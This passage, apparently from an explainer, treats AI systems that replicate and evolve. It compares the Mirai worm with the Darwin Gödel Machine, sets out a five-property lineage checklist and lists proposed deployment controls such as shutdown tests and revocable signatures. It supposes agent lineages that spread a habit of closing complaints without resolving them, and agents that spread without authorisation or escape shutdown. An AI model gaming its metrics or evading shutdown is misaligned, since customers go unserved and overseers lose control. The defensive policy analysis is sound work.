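Many defences that worked against earlier worms should still help. During the Mirai outbreak, internet providers notified customers with infected devices and limited their access to a short list of safe websites. Anthropic recommends doing this again and points to a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected devices. These measures reduce the number of machines available to any replicator, whether or not it can evolve.

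### When a deployed system has become a lineage

AI systems could also start evolving inside a company, without escaping. Suppose a customer-service agent writes notes about what works and starts helper agents when it is busy. If every helper begins with only the original instructions, changes don't accumulate. But if helpers inherit their parent's notes, add their own and start further helpers, they form separate lineages. If a program then gives more work to whichever lineage closes the most complaints, the lineages compete, and a habit of closing complaints without resolving them could spread.

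Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask about any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?", and they list five properties to check. The table applies these to Mirai and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the population of coding agents that rewrite their own code.

| Property | What to look for | Mirai | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system starts new instances on its own | Yes | Yes, in a cycle that researchers set up |
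| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools, code or fine-tuning persist in new instances | Yes, through copied code | Yes, through inherited code |
| Variation | The system rewrites, fine-tunes, merges or otherwise modifies itself | No, people wrote new versions | Yes |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, popularity, profit or survival affect what continues | Yes, through removal by defenders | Yes, through test scores |
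| Access | The system can reach browsers, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures | Yes, through devices on the internet | Limited to programming tasks |

A system that combined Mirai's unauthorised spread with the Darwin Gödel Machine's ability to modify itself would be much closer to the ecosystem scenario than either one is.

A system may have all five properties and still not evolve, if its copies don't inherit the parts that vary, or if the differences don't affect how many copies it leaves. Rana and Singh recognise this when they ask for evidence of a "functional evolutionary loop", but they give no minimum values for the properties. Regulators would still need to measure how many working copies each instance leaves, how much of a useful difference survives each round of copying, and how quickly new instances replace old ones.

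Their proposed limits on release are more concrete. They want developers to prohibit agents from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves without supervision, to isolate running agents from other systems, and to have independent logs of high-risk actions. Developers would also test whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Cloud providers could then refuse to run a variant whose signature had been revoked, but revocation wouldn't stop an agent running on a hijacked television box without the owner's knowledge.
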